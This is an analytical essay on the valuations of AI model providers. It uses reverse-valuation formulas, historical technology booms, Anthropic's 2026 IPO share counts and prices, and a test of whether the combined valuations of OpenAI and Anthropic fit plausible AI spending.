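Amazon Web Services began renting out storage and computers over the internet in 2006 and has cut its prices more than 100 times since then. Its operating margin still rose from about 19 percent in 2015, on revenue of $7.9 billion, to 37 percent in 2024, on revenue of $107.6 billion. Computers became cheaper to buy and run throughout that time, and Amazon did not have to pass on the whole saving. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence of falling profits unless the cost of serving customers is also known.

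Customers had built their software around Amazon's own databases and other services, and paid a fee to move data out. Few rivals could afford the data centres. Google could, but it did not report a quarterly operating profit from its cloud business until 2023. Customers also gained, especially new companies that no longer had to buy servers before they had any sales.

Amazon's shareholders paid very little for its cloud business. At the end of 2006, the stock market valued the whole of Amazon, including its retail business, at about $16 billion. The cloud division's operating profit in 2024 was more than twice that.

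### What separated the winners from the losers

| | Control of a standard | Cost of switching supplier | Limits on entry | Price investors paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Little | Low where lines competed | Parliament's permission, often granted | Very high in 1845 |
| US fibre | None | Low | Few while lenders were willing | Very high in 2000 |
| US airlines | None | Low | Few after 1978 | Varied |
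| Microsoft | Strong | High | Rivals lacked programs | Low in 1986, very high in 1999 |
| Amazon's cloud | Partial | High | Cost of data centres | Low in 2006 |

High investment costs alone did not protect companies from competition. Railways and fibre networks were expensive, but investors were willing to fund several competing networks at once. The cost of data centres kept companies out of cloud computing partly because few outsiders in 2006 saw how profitable it would become. AI companies lack that advantage because the size of the opportunity is obvious.

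Ritter argues that companies earn more than a normal return only if something limits new competitors and their employees do not take the gains as pay. Neither condition depends on growth. Cigarette companies earned very good returns for their shareholders while their industry declined and paid enormous legal settlements. Both conditions are in doubt for model providers. Anthropic's employees already receive a large part of their pay in shares, and Midttun and Eek-Nielsen, of the Nordic bank Nordea, argue that switching costs are unusually low because the core product is still a chat window. Their argument applies better to individual users than to businesses that have built a model into their software. Those businesses are more like Amazon's cloud customers, who find it harder to switch, though gateways like Vercel's make switching models easier.

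### How quickly extra profit fades

Nordhaus based his estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation on data for American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that if innovators kept the gains from higher productivity, prices would fall by less than costs and profits would rise. Profits above the normal return were only about 0.19 percent of the value of the capital in use per year.

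Investors can make more use of Nordhaus's other estimate, that the extra profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year. If a company earns an extra $10 billion next year, and the amount then falls by a fixed percentage every year, its value today is:

- next year's profit ÷ (discount rate + yearly fade)

| Yearly fade | Value of the extra profit at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
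| 5% | $67 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion |
| 20% | $33 billion |
| 40% | $20 billion |

If extra profit fades at Nordhaus's rate, it is worth a third of what it would be worth if it lasted forever. Microsoft's profit was still growing 14 years after it went public, while many fibre companies never earned any extra profit. Anyone who forecasts that an AI company's profit won't fade is assuming that the company will resemble Microsoft, and needs evidence that it has the same kind of protection from competition.

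Nordhaus's data end before the rise of today's largest technology companies, and companies may now keep a larger share of the benefits from new technology. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American listed company charged 21 percent more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980, and 61 percent more in 2016. Critics argue that much of the increase disappears if marketing and management count as production costs. The increase was also concentrated among a minority of companies, so even if it is real, it does not justify assuming that a typical company's profits will fade slowly.

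### National growth and returns to shareholders

Ritter tested whether shareholders do better in countries that grow faster. For 16 countries, he compared yearly growth in income per person with the yearly return on shares from 1900 to 2002, both adjusted for inflation. The correlation was −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that shares tended to return less in countries that grew faster. Japan's income per person grew by 2.9 percent a year and its shares returned 4.1 percent, while South Africa's income per person grew by only 0.9 percent and its shares returned 6.7 percent.

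A correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in six (p = 0.16), so the result does not show that growth harms shareholders. But a century of data also contains no sign of the benefit most people expect. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 21 countries and to 2019, and found a correlation of −0.31. For 15 emerging markets since 1988, the correlation was a statistically insignificant 0.19.

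Much of the explanation is that growth needs capital, and companies issue new shares to the people who supply it. If a company doubles its profit but also doubles its number of shares, each existing share earns the same as before. Hsu and colleagues found that growth in earnings per share did correlate with higher returns in emerging markets, at 0.54. If OpenAI sold enough shares to cover its expected cash needs, and this left its existing owners with about three-quarters of the company, its profit would have to be a third higher for them to earn as much as before.

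Growth can also go to new companies instead of existing ones. Railways made up 63 percent of the American stock market's value in 1900 and 0.2 percent a century later. By then, computing and drug companies, which had barely existed in 1900, made up about a third.

Share prices explain some of the rest, because investors tend to pay more when they expect fast growth. According to a study summarised by the CFA Institute (2015), returns depend mainly on valuations rather than economic growth. All of this evidence comes from comparisons between countries, so it can't be used to predict which AI companies will do well. But it is a reason against buying a broad set of AI shares solely because AI will make the economy grow.

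### Can prices collapse without a mania?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how share prices could rise and then collapse even if every investor were rational. In its model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. A few companies try it on a small scale, so a failure would hardly affect the wider economy. Investors can spread this risk across many shares, so they accept a low return for bearing it. Good news about the technology then raises expected profits and share prices.

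As a new technology becomes more likely to succeed, companies across the economy prepare to adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt almost everyone at once, so investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares. They demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

Suppose each share of a company is expected to earn $5 a year forever and investors require a 7 percent annual return, so a share is worth $71. Good news raises expected earnings to $8 a year and the price to $114. When the technology spreads throughout the economy, investors require a 12 percent return, and the price falls 41 percent to $67 even though expected earnings are still $8.

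Pástor and Veronesi found the pattern they predicted in American internet shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the tendency of Nasdaq shares to move with the wider market doubled, and their volatility tripled. American railway shares behaved similarly around 1857. Their model also explains why technological revolutions seem to end in crashes so often. Researchers study the technologies that succeeded, which are the ones whose risks spread to the whole economy, but investors at the time could not know which technologies would succeed.

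The British railway mania fits the theory less well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that a rise in this kind of risk explained the fall in prices. Odlyzko goes further and argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough traffic to pay for the new lines.

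A fall in AI shares would therefore not prove that buyers had been foolish or that AI had disappointed, though anyone who bought at the top would lose just as much whether or not those things were true.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A few famous examples, all chosen by people who know how they ended, cannot establish the odds that AI investors will lose money. Payden & Rygel, an asset manager, cites the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's warning that historical analogies often mislead more than they clarify. The booms also differ in scale. Fortune (2026) puts projected AI infrastructure spending at 2 to 3 percent of American GDP a year, while Odlyzko's comparison implies that British railway spending reached about 7 percent of GDP in 1847.

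AI chips also lose their value much faster than track or cable. If customers arrive four years later than expected, a fibre cable that works for 25 years still has 21 left, while a chip with a useful life of six years has two. A new owner could hold a bankrupt fibre network until demand arrived, but nobody can do the same with a data centre full of old chips, although its building and power supply will last. This makes overbuilding more expensive for AI investors. But a glut of chips should end sooner. If companies stopped buying chips and the ones they had were evenly spread in age, they would retire a sixth of their capacity every year, and rental prices could recover.

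Profitable companies paid for much of the early AI spending, whereas the fibre companies relied heavily on debt. Using profits instead of debt makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, though the hyperscalers' recent borrowing has weakened that protection. But using profits doesn't raise the return on the chips, and railway shareholders lost most of their investment even though they had put in their own money. Rich companies can also keep spending on a poor investment for longer, because no lender forces them to stop.

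AI revenue has grown far faster than sales did in any of the earlier cases. Amazon's cloud business took 16 years to reach $80 billion in yearly sales, while Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to an estimated $80 billion in ten months. This is the best reason to think AI will avoid the years-long wait for paying traffic that the fibre networks faced. But customers who can adopt a product in months may be able to leave it as quickly, and investors can easily pay too much for fast growth. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices rise and collapse most for technologies that are highly uncertain and spread quickly.

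## Calculating what a share price requires

People who bought Microsoft shares at the end of 1999 were right to expect growth, but they paid for more of it than the company delivered. Investors can check for this before buying by using reverse valuation, which calculates the revenue and margins needed to justify a company's current price. They can then compare these requirements, which are not forecasts, with the company's current sales and earnings.

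### A shortcut for distant profits

Most of the cash that model providers might earn for their owners is many years away, so a rough calculation can ignore the first ten years. If investors require 15 percent a year, $100 invested today must grow to $405 by the end of year ten. Suppose the company's free cash flow then grows by 2 percent a year forever. At the end of year ten, the company is worth the following year's free cash flow divided by 13 percent, the required return minus the growth rate. To be worth $405, it must generate about $52 of free cash flow in year ten.

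In general, if V is today's price, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate after year ten:

- year-ten cash flow = V × (1 + r)^10 × (r − g) ÷ (1 + g)

At a discount rate of 15 percent and growth of 2 percent after year ten, a company's free cash flow in year ten must be about 52 percent of its price today. For Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that is $498 billion. If Anthropic kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash flow, it would need almost $2 trillion of revenue that year.

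### Peterson's full calculation

The shortcut asks too much of a company that generates cash before year ten. Peterson counts the cash from every year:

- λP = sum, for t = 1 to T, of [R_t × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]
- R_t = R_0 × (R_T ÷ R_0)^(t ÷ T)
- m_t = m_0 + (m_T − m_0) × t ÷ T

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| P | Announced price of the whole company | $965 billion |
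| λ | Share of that price that the company's operations have to justify | 1 |
| T | Number of years before steady growth begins | 10 |
| R_0 | Yearly sales pace at the start | $47 billion |
| R_t, R_T | Revenue in year t and in year T | R_T is the unknown |
| m_0, m_t, m_T | Free cash flow as a share of revenue at the start, in year t and in year T | −10%, rising evenly to 25% |
| r | Discount rate | 15% |
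| g | Yearly growth in cash after year T | 2% |
| q | Share of the value after year T that the calculation counts | 1 |

The sum gives today's value of the first ten years' cash, and the last term gives today's value of the cash from all later years. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year. An analyst sets λ below 1 if part of the price is backed by cash in the bank, or if the announced price is too high. Private investors often hold preferred shares with protections that ordinary shares lack, so applying their price to every share can overstate what a company is worth.

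The unknown, R_T, appears in both parts of the formula, so the usual method is to try different values until the two sides match. For Anthropic, they match when R_T is $1.469 trillion, which requires revenue to grow by 41 percent a year.

| | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $66 billion | −6.5% | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| Year 5 | $263 billion | 7.5% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
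| Year 8 | $738 billion | 18% | $133 billion | $43 billion |
| Year 10 | $1,469 billion | 25% | $367 billion | $91 billion |
| All ten years | | | | $253 billion |
| After year 10 | | | | $712 billion |

The first ten years account for $253 billion of the $965 billion, leaving $712 billion, or 74 percent, for the later years. The year-ten cash flow therefore has to be $367 billion, which is 74 percent of the $498 billion from the shortcut.

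At its March valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten under the same assumptions. If the discount rate is 10 percent and the cash margin reaches 40 percent, the required revenue falls to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic.

Subscriptions would cover little of the larger figure, $1.32 trillion. In February 2026, about 9 million people had paid OpenAI accounts through work, and consumer subscriptions had passed 50 million. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year, about 4 percent of that figure. If OpenAI sold only access to its models, the other $1.27 trillion would have to come from customers who pay by usage.

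OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising, bought into service businesses, and proposed taking a share of the income from scientific discoveries. But a services business as large as the consulting company Accenture, which generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, would supply only about 3 percent of the cash OpenAI needs in year ten.

### Which assumption matters most

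Peterson changed one assumption at a time to see how far the revenue requirement moved.

| Change to the reference case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | |
| Discount rate is 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion | −57% |
| Cash margin reaches 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | −40% |
| Operations justify 75% of the price | $982 billion | $1,090 billion | −26% |
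| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion | +11% |
| Only half the value after year ten counts | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion | +63% |

The discount rate affects the requirement most. Lowering it by five percentage points reduces the requirement more than raising the margin by 15 points does, because a lower rate both reduces how much the investment must grow over the first ten years and makes each dollar of later cash more valuable.

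However, a lower discount rate means that the buyer will accept a lower return, not that the company is any better. If Anthropic followed the path to $638 billion of revenue, someone who bought it at $965 billion would earn 10 percent a year. An investor who wanted 15 percent would have overpaid, even though Anthropic's sales had grown more than 13-fold.

The margin is the more important assumption about the business itself, and it could turn out lower than assumed. If cash margins reached 15 percent instead of 25 percent, the two companies' joint requirement would rise by 74 percent. The value after year ten also matters, and it depends on profits lasting long after anyone can forecast them. If cash flow stayed flat forever after year ten, the joint requirement would rise by 13 percent.

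Doubling the starting sales figure lowers the required revenue by only 2 to 3 percent, because cash from the early years is a small part of the total. It has a larger effect on the growth needed to reach that revenue. Anthropic would have to grow by about 31 percent a year if it started from $94 billion, compared with 41 percent from $47 billion.

Early losses matter more for OpenAI. In Peterson's reference case, the company generates a net $14.6 billion of cash over the first five years, but OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Spreading that loss evenly over the five years raises the required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. In the case with a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent margin, it rises from $347 billion to $443 billion. OpenAI reportedly projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would leave it six more years to add the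 $93 billion needed to reach $443 billion.

### How many Anthropic shares to count

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested to buyers, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the offering consisted of 980 million shares and raised about $79.4 billion for the company. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price.

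Most headlines valued the company at $1.5 trillion, but the total depends on which shares are included.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| "Shares outstanding" on Google Finance | 7.6 billion | $0.63 trillion |
| All shares in issue after the sale | about 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and stock units | about 16.1 billion | $1.34 trillion |
| Press reports' "fully diluted" total | about 18 billion | $1.49 trillion |

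Anthropic's November 10 filing lists 13.09 billion shares after the offering, 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion stock units that employees have yet to receive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The offering later grew by 155 million shares, which raises the share count to about 13.2 billion if Anthropic issued all of them. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at a price of $96, which also implies about 13.2 billion shares. The same page lists only 7.6 billion shares, probably because it leaves out a class of stock.

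Anthropic has five classes of shares. A valuation should count both Class A shares, which the public can buy, and Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, because they have the same right to any profits. Classes T, F and E have no economic rights. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters but adds nothing to the company's market value.

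The share count should also include options and stock units, because employees who receive shares will share in future profits. But counting each option as a full share slightly overstates the cost to the other shareholders. If an employee pays $20 to exercise an option on an $83 share, the other shareholders give up only $63.

The largest total is the Financial Times figure of $1.49 trillion, which Dina (2026) cites in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. It implies almost two billion more shares than Bot Mutiny's list, perhaps because it includes shares set aside for future employees. The calculations below use 18 billion shares, the count used in most published valuations. Using 16.1 billion instead would lower the company's total value by about a tenth.

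| | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.00 trillion |
| First-day close | $97.17 | $1.74 trillion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| Close on December 3 | $119.68 | $2.15 trillion |

The opening price comes from Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the first close from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December price from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

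### What Anthropic's buyers were paying for

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares were partly paying for cash the company already had. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two share sales brought in another $105 billion before fees. Subtracting this total of about $237 billion from the company's value at the offering price leaves $1.25 trillion for its operations to justify, so λ is 0.84.

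The table applies Peterson's formula to two of the share prices. It starts from $80 billion of revenue, Sacra's estimate of the run rate in October, and keeps Peterson's other assumptions.

| | At $83 | At $119.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of operations | $1.25 trillion | $1.91 trillion |
| Year-ten revenue at a 15% discount rate and 25% cash margin | $1.9 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Yearly growth needed | 37% | 43% |
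| Year-ten revenue at a 10% discount rate and 40% cash margin | $0.5 trillion | $0.77 trillion |
| Yearly growth needed | 20% | 25% |

The easier case assumes growth of 20 percent a year, which would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47 percent in the third quarter alone. But it also requires Anthropic to keep a 40 percent cash margin, after training, taxes and marketplace fees, for decades in a market where prices have been falling quickly.

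Anthropic's bankers mostly used a simpler method. Wang reports in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that they applied a multiple to the company's own forecast of its 2028 revenue. The offering price valued the company's operations at about 6.4 times that revenue. By comparison, Palantir was trading at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX at 41.6 times.

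A revenue multiple doesn't show the assumptions behind a cash calculation, such as the cash margin. A price of 6.4 times revenue is about 26 times yearly cash at a 25 percent cash margin, but 64 times at a 10 percent margin. Comparing Anthropic with Palantir can show which is cheaper relative to sales, but both could be overpriced.

### Why rival valuations differ

Analysts who valued Anthropic in 2026 reached answers from $144 billion to more than $1 trillion.

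| | Value | Revenue needed or expected | Margin | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson, reference case | $965 billion | $1.47 trillion in year ten | 25%, cash | 15% |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5%, before tax | 9.74% |
| New Constructs, low case | $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 20%, after tax | – |
| New Constructs, price test | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10%, after tax | – |
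| PitchBook, June 2026 | $965 billion | $345–450 billion in 2030 | 30–35%, cash | 12% |

Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, expects less revenue than Peterson's reference case requires but values Anthropic more highly, mainly because he uses a lower discount rate. His inputs, listed by 金融界, include $3 of extra revenue for each dollar invested. Anthropic would generate about $200 billion of cash in 2036 if it paid a quarter of its profit in tax and its growth slowed to 2 percent after that year. The cash generated after 2036 would be worth about $1.04 trillion today at Damodaran's discount rate of 9.74 percent, compared with $0.39 trillion at Peterson's 15 percent.

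Damodaran's valuation almost matches the offering price, but it depends heavily on how large the market becomes. His range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

*‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports a calculation by New Constructs, a stock research firm, of what Anthropic would have to earn to justify the $2 trillion valuation that some investors had expected. The firm found that Anthropic would need $358 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, about twice what Nvidia made over the latest 12 months. Anthropic's revenue would have to be about 1.4 times the combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle.

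The required revenue sounds impossible largely because New Constructs assumes a margin of only 10 percent. At 25 percent, the same profit would require $1.4 trillion of revenue. That profit, $358 billion, is close to the $367 billion of cash in Peterson's reference case, but Peterson's case supports less than half the price. New Constructs must therefore be using a much lower discount rate. If profit stayed at $358 billion forever after reaching that level, it would be worth about $2 trillion today at a discount rate of 8.5 percent and less than $700 billion at 15 percent.

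The $144 billion valuation assumes that Anthropic's growth slows to 20 percent a year from 2028. New Constructs puts the value at $1.1 trillion if growth is 36 percent, so the growth assumption explains much of the gap with Damodaran's valuation. But the $144 billion case still ends with $89 billion of yearly profit, which would be worth about $500 billion today at a discount rate of 8.5 percent.

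Early losses probably account for much of the remaining difference. New Constructs assumes the margin will take ten years to reach 20 percent and puts the 2025 margin at minus 175 percent. Anthropic's operating margin had already reached 8 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The low case also implies revenue of about $121 billion in 2028, below Anthropic's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion. Anthropic has an incentive to forecast high revenue, but the low case requires both a sudden slowdown in growth and a long wait for profit.

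PitchBook's estimate of the revenue needed to justify the same $965 billion valuation is much lower than Peterson's, mainly because PitchBook requires the revenue by 2030. It calculates that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow that year, growing by 3 percent a year afterwards. Revenue would have to grow sevenfold in four years from the $50 billion that Anthropic expected as its run rate in June. When Peterson shortens the forecast to five years, the revenue Anthropic needs also falls, to $815 billion, but revenue has to grow by 77 percent a year.

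PitchBook didn't think this was the most likely outcome. Its base case valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion. Its bull case, with gross margins of at least 55 percent, valued the company at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The offering price five months later was in the bull-case range. If Anthropic met its forecast for 2028, its revenue would have to grow by only about a third a year for the next two years to reach the bottom of PitchBook's required revenue range.

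### Phalippou's objection

These precise calculations may give false confidence. Phalippou (2026) argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the mathematics can be perfect while the inputs are little more than guesses. The leading company in AI can change within months, so nobody knows Anthropic's margin in 2036, let alone its cash flow in 2045. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four model providers on Arena, a public ranking with scores around 1,500.

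Phalippou is right that no formula can turn these guesses into knowledge. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue is wide enough by itself to make Anthropic look very cheap or very expensive at $83. An analyst who reports a single value without the range overstates how much is known.

A reverse valuation works out what a buyer has to believe about Anthropic's earnings to accept the price. This claims less than a forecast of those earnings, and a buyer who finds the required beliefs implausible can reject the price without knowing the future. Phalippou also works backward from the price, calculating that a $1.4 trillion valuation at 25 times earnings requires about $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20 percent net margin.

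That calculation doesn't account for the years a buyer may wait for a return. If a buyer paid $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, required a return of 10 percent a year and received nothing for ten years, the company would then need to be worth $3.6 trillion. At 25 times earnings, it would need $145 billion of annual profit and about $726 billion of annual revenue. The formula is useful even though nobody knows whether Anthropic will reach either figure.

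Phalippou also defends valuation in private equity, where a buyer uses a business plan to work out the highest price it can pay and still earn a target return. An investor can use reverse valuation with the same discipline by writing down the revenue and margin that the share price requires in 2028 or 2030, then checking whether the company is on course.

A single path can still mislead, because a price reflects many possible outcomes. Suppose Anthropic has a 30 percent chance of being worth $4 trillion and a 70 percent chance of being worth $400 billion. Its average value is then $1.48 trillion, even though it will probably be worth far less. A buyer at that price doesn't have to think the $4 trillion outcome is likely, but has to be able to bear the loss if it doesn't happen.

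### What the November share falls revealed

Technology shares fell sharply in the weeks around Anthropic's offering. Damodaran reports that on November 5, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq index fell almost 6 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4 percent. By November 18, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the exchange, was 13 percent below its early October peak. In *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, Nolan (2026) links the sell-off to Anthropic's price range, which was well below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier.

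A share price falls when investors expect less profit, require a higher return, or both. Forced sales can also lower it for a while. The price alone doesn't show which of these happened, and any of them can happen without a fall in AI use.

A small change in the return investors require, or in the growth they expect, can lower a company's value considerably, as Anthropic's offering price illustrates. In the easier case, revenue grows by 20 percent a year to about $495 billion, and the operations are worth $1.25 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate. If investors required 11 percent instead, the value would fall by 16 percent to $1.05 trillion, even with the same expected sales. The value would fall by the same amount if investors still required 10 percent but expected revenue to grow by 18 percent a year, which is still a fivefold increase in ten years.

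Baker (2026) favours the profit explanation in *On the Money*. Baker says the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in the week to November 20, and that many in the industry blamed slower growth in AI revenue. Baker thinks the deeper problem is that cheap Chinese models are good enough for most work. At 50 cents per million tokens, $500 billion of annual revenue would require a quintillion tokens a year, enough to write 75 trillion papers of 20 pages each.

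Slower growth is a good reason for the shares to fall, but Baker overstates what the companies need to survive in saying they must take in at least $1 trillion a year to cover their costs. The computing Anthropic has ordered for October 2026 through 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. A trillion dollars is closer to the revenue Damodaran expects in 2036 to justify the share price. A company can miss that target and lose half its market value while still paying its bills.

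Higher interest rates are another possible cause. Damodaran wrote that they had "soared" in 2026. When safe bonds pay more, investors usually want a higher return from shares too. If the required return rises from 10 to 11 percent, the present value of cash due in two years falls by about 2 percent, while that of cash due in 15 years falls by about 13 percent. Shares in companies that expect most of their profits far in the future, such as model providers, should therefore fall the most.

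Comparing different kinds of AI company can help separate the causes. Damodaran divides these companies into three groups and argues that their interests are starting to diverge. The last column of the table shows what would happen if companies built fewer data centres.

| Group | Examples | How it earns money from AI | Effect of less building |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | Nvidia, makers of electrical equipment | Sells parts for data centres | Sales fall almost at once |
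| AI builders | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Builds data centres and rents them out | More cash now, less capacity to rent later |
| AI product firms | Anthropic, OpenAI, Palantir | Sells AI products and services | Computing may stay scarce and expensive |

All three depend on a fourth group, the customers. If customers lost interest in AI, product firms would lose sales, builders would lose tenants and suppliers would lose orders. If investors thought only that builders were spending too much, suppliers' shares should fall, while builders' shares might even rise. Cheaper computing would hurt builders but could help product firms. Damodaran suggests that investors may have begun to distinguish between the groups in November, instead of buying or selling them all together.

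Anthropic's first day of trading fits that suggestion. Its shares closed 17 percent above the offering price, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The rise may also reflect a shortage of shares. Orders were almost seven times the number on offer, and the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company.

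Over the next two weeks, the price fell to $73.85 and then rose by 62 percent to $119.68. Customers' use of Claude can't have changed nearly that much. Some buyers may have been anticipating Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq 100, which *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, says will happen soon. Managers of funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, whatever they think of the company's profits.

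## Checking whether all the valuations can be right together

A reverse valuation tests one company at a time. Several rivals can each pass with a plausible share of the market, even if those shares add up to more than the whole market. To catch this, investors have to add up the revenue needed to justify all the companies' valuations and compare the total with what customers might spend.

### Five companies that each need 30 percent

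Suppose customers will spend $1 trillion on an AI service in year ten, and five companies compete for it. Each company's investors expect it to win 30 percent of the market and keep a quarter of its revenue as cash. With a 15 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth after year ten, they would pay about $145 billion for each company.

| | What the five prices assume | What the market allows |
|---|---|---|
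| Combined market share | 150% | 100% |
| Combined revenue in year ten | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Combined cash in year ten | $375 billion | $250 billion |
| Combined value today | $727 billion | $485 billion |

Anyone who buys all five companies pays 50 percent more than they are worth together. Buying only one may still work out well, because one company could win its 30 percent share, leaving the other four with an average of 17.5 percent each.

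The problem remains even if the prices are bets on which single company will take the whole market. A 30 percent chance of winning is worth about as much as a certain 30 percent share, but five companies can't each have a 30 percent chance, because the chances would also add up to 150 percent.

In *The Big Market Delusion*, Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue that overconfidence makes this mistake common. The promise of a huge market attracts founders and investors who overrate their own chances, and together they overprice the companies until a correction follows. Their examples are online retail, online advertising and cannabis. Damodaran (2019) adds that in the 1980s, personal computer makers told similar stories about big markets. In an interview described in Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, Damodaran says, "You have to be overconfident to be an entrepreneur," and says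 the same of venture capitalists.

The AI market may grow as big as hoped, and many AI companies could still fail. Online retail became enormous, but many of the companies that expected to dominate it in 1999 failed.

The test is a poor guide to when prices will fall. In 2024, Damodaran calculated that Nvidia's value of almost $3 trillion required an AI chip market of about $1 trillion a year, assuming Nvidia kept its high margins and a 60 percent share. The highest estimates for the entire AI market were then $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Damodaran gradually sold his Nvidia shares and concedes that he would have made more by holding them longer. Nvidia's data-centre sales have now reached an annual rate of more than 70 percent of the $600 billion he thought it needed, although AI's final customers still spend far less than $2 trillion.

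### What OpenAI and Anthropic need from the same customers

Peterson checks whether OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation could both be right. He starts with a spending pool, meaning everything that final customers worldwide pay for AI software and services in a year, including work that AI completes for them. He counts each payment once and leaves out sales between model providers. The two companies' joint revenue from the pool is:

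- spending pool × *c* × *s*

Here *c* is the fraction of customers' spending that reaches model providers, and *s* is the fraction of the providers' revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows what *c* × *s* would have to be in 2036 for three possible pools.

| Discount rate and eventual cash margin | Joint revenue needed | $2 trillion pool | $5 trillion pool | $10 trillion pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
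| 15% and 15% | $4.85 trillion | 242.3% | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 15% and 25% (stricter case) | $2.79 trillion | 139.5% | 55.8% | 27.9% |
| 15% and 40% | $1.68 trillion | 83.8% | 33.5% | 16.8% |
| 10% and 40% (easier case) | $0.73 trillion | 36.6% | 14.7% | 7.3% |

In the stricter case, a $2 trillion pool of AI spending is too small to justify both valuations, even if all of it goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. A $5 trillion pool is large enough in principle, but if the two companies took 80 percent of model providers' revenue, the providers would have to receive 70 cents of every dollar spent. In the easier case, the providers would need only 18 cents.

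The companies can't choose their share freely. Peterson points out that higher fees bring in more money per use but can also make AI unprofitable for some businesses that would otherwise have adopted it. A provider that tries to take more of the pool may therefore slow its growth.

Valuations have also risen. Peterson repeats the test with $1.43 trillion for OpenAI, based on reports of a funding round still under negotiation, and $2 trillion for Anthropic, slightly less than its market value in early December. Together, the companies would need $5.37 trillion in yearly revenue in the stricter case, more than the $5 trillion pool. They would need $1.41 trillion in the easier case, or 28.3 percent of the pool.

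Other companies' investors are counting on the same customers. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* of a June 2026 interview, Damodaran says SpaceX's older businesses were too small to sustain a trillion-dollar company, and that buying the AI company xAI changed the story. If $1 trillion of SpaceX's value depended on AI, AI customers would have to supply roughly another $1.5 trillion in revenue under Peterson's stricter assumptions.

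### How far the pool would have to grow

Damodaran's estimate of $250 billion is a reasonable starting point for what customers pay for AI products and services today. The last column below compares each pool with current world output, which is about $120 trillion a year.

| Pool in 2036 | Multiple of today's AI revenue | Yearly growth needed | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 8 | 23% | 1.7% |
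| $5 trillion | 20 | 35% | 4.2% |
| $10 trillion | 40 | 45% | 8.3% |

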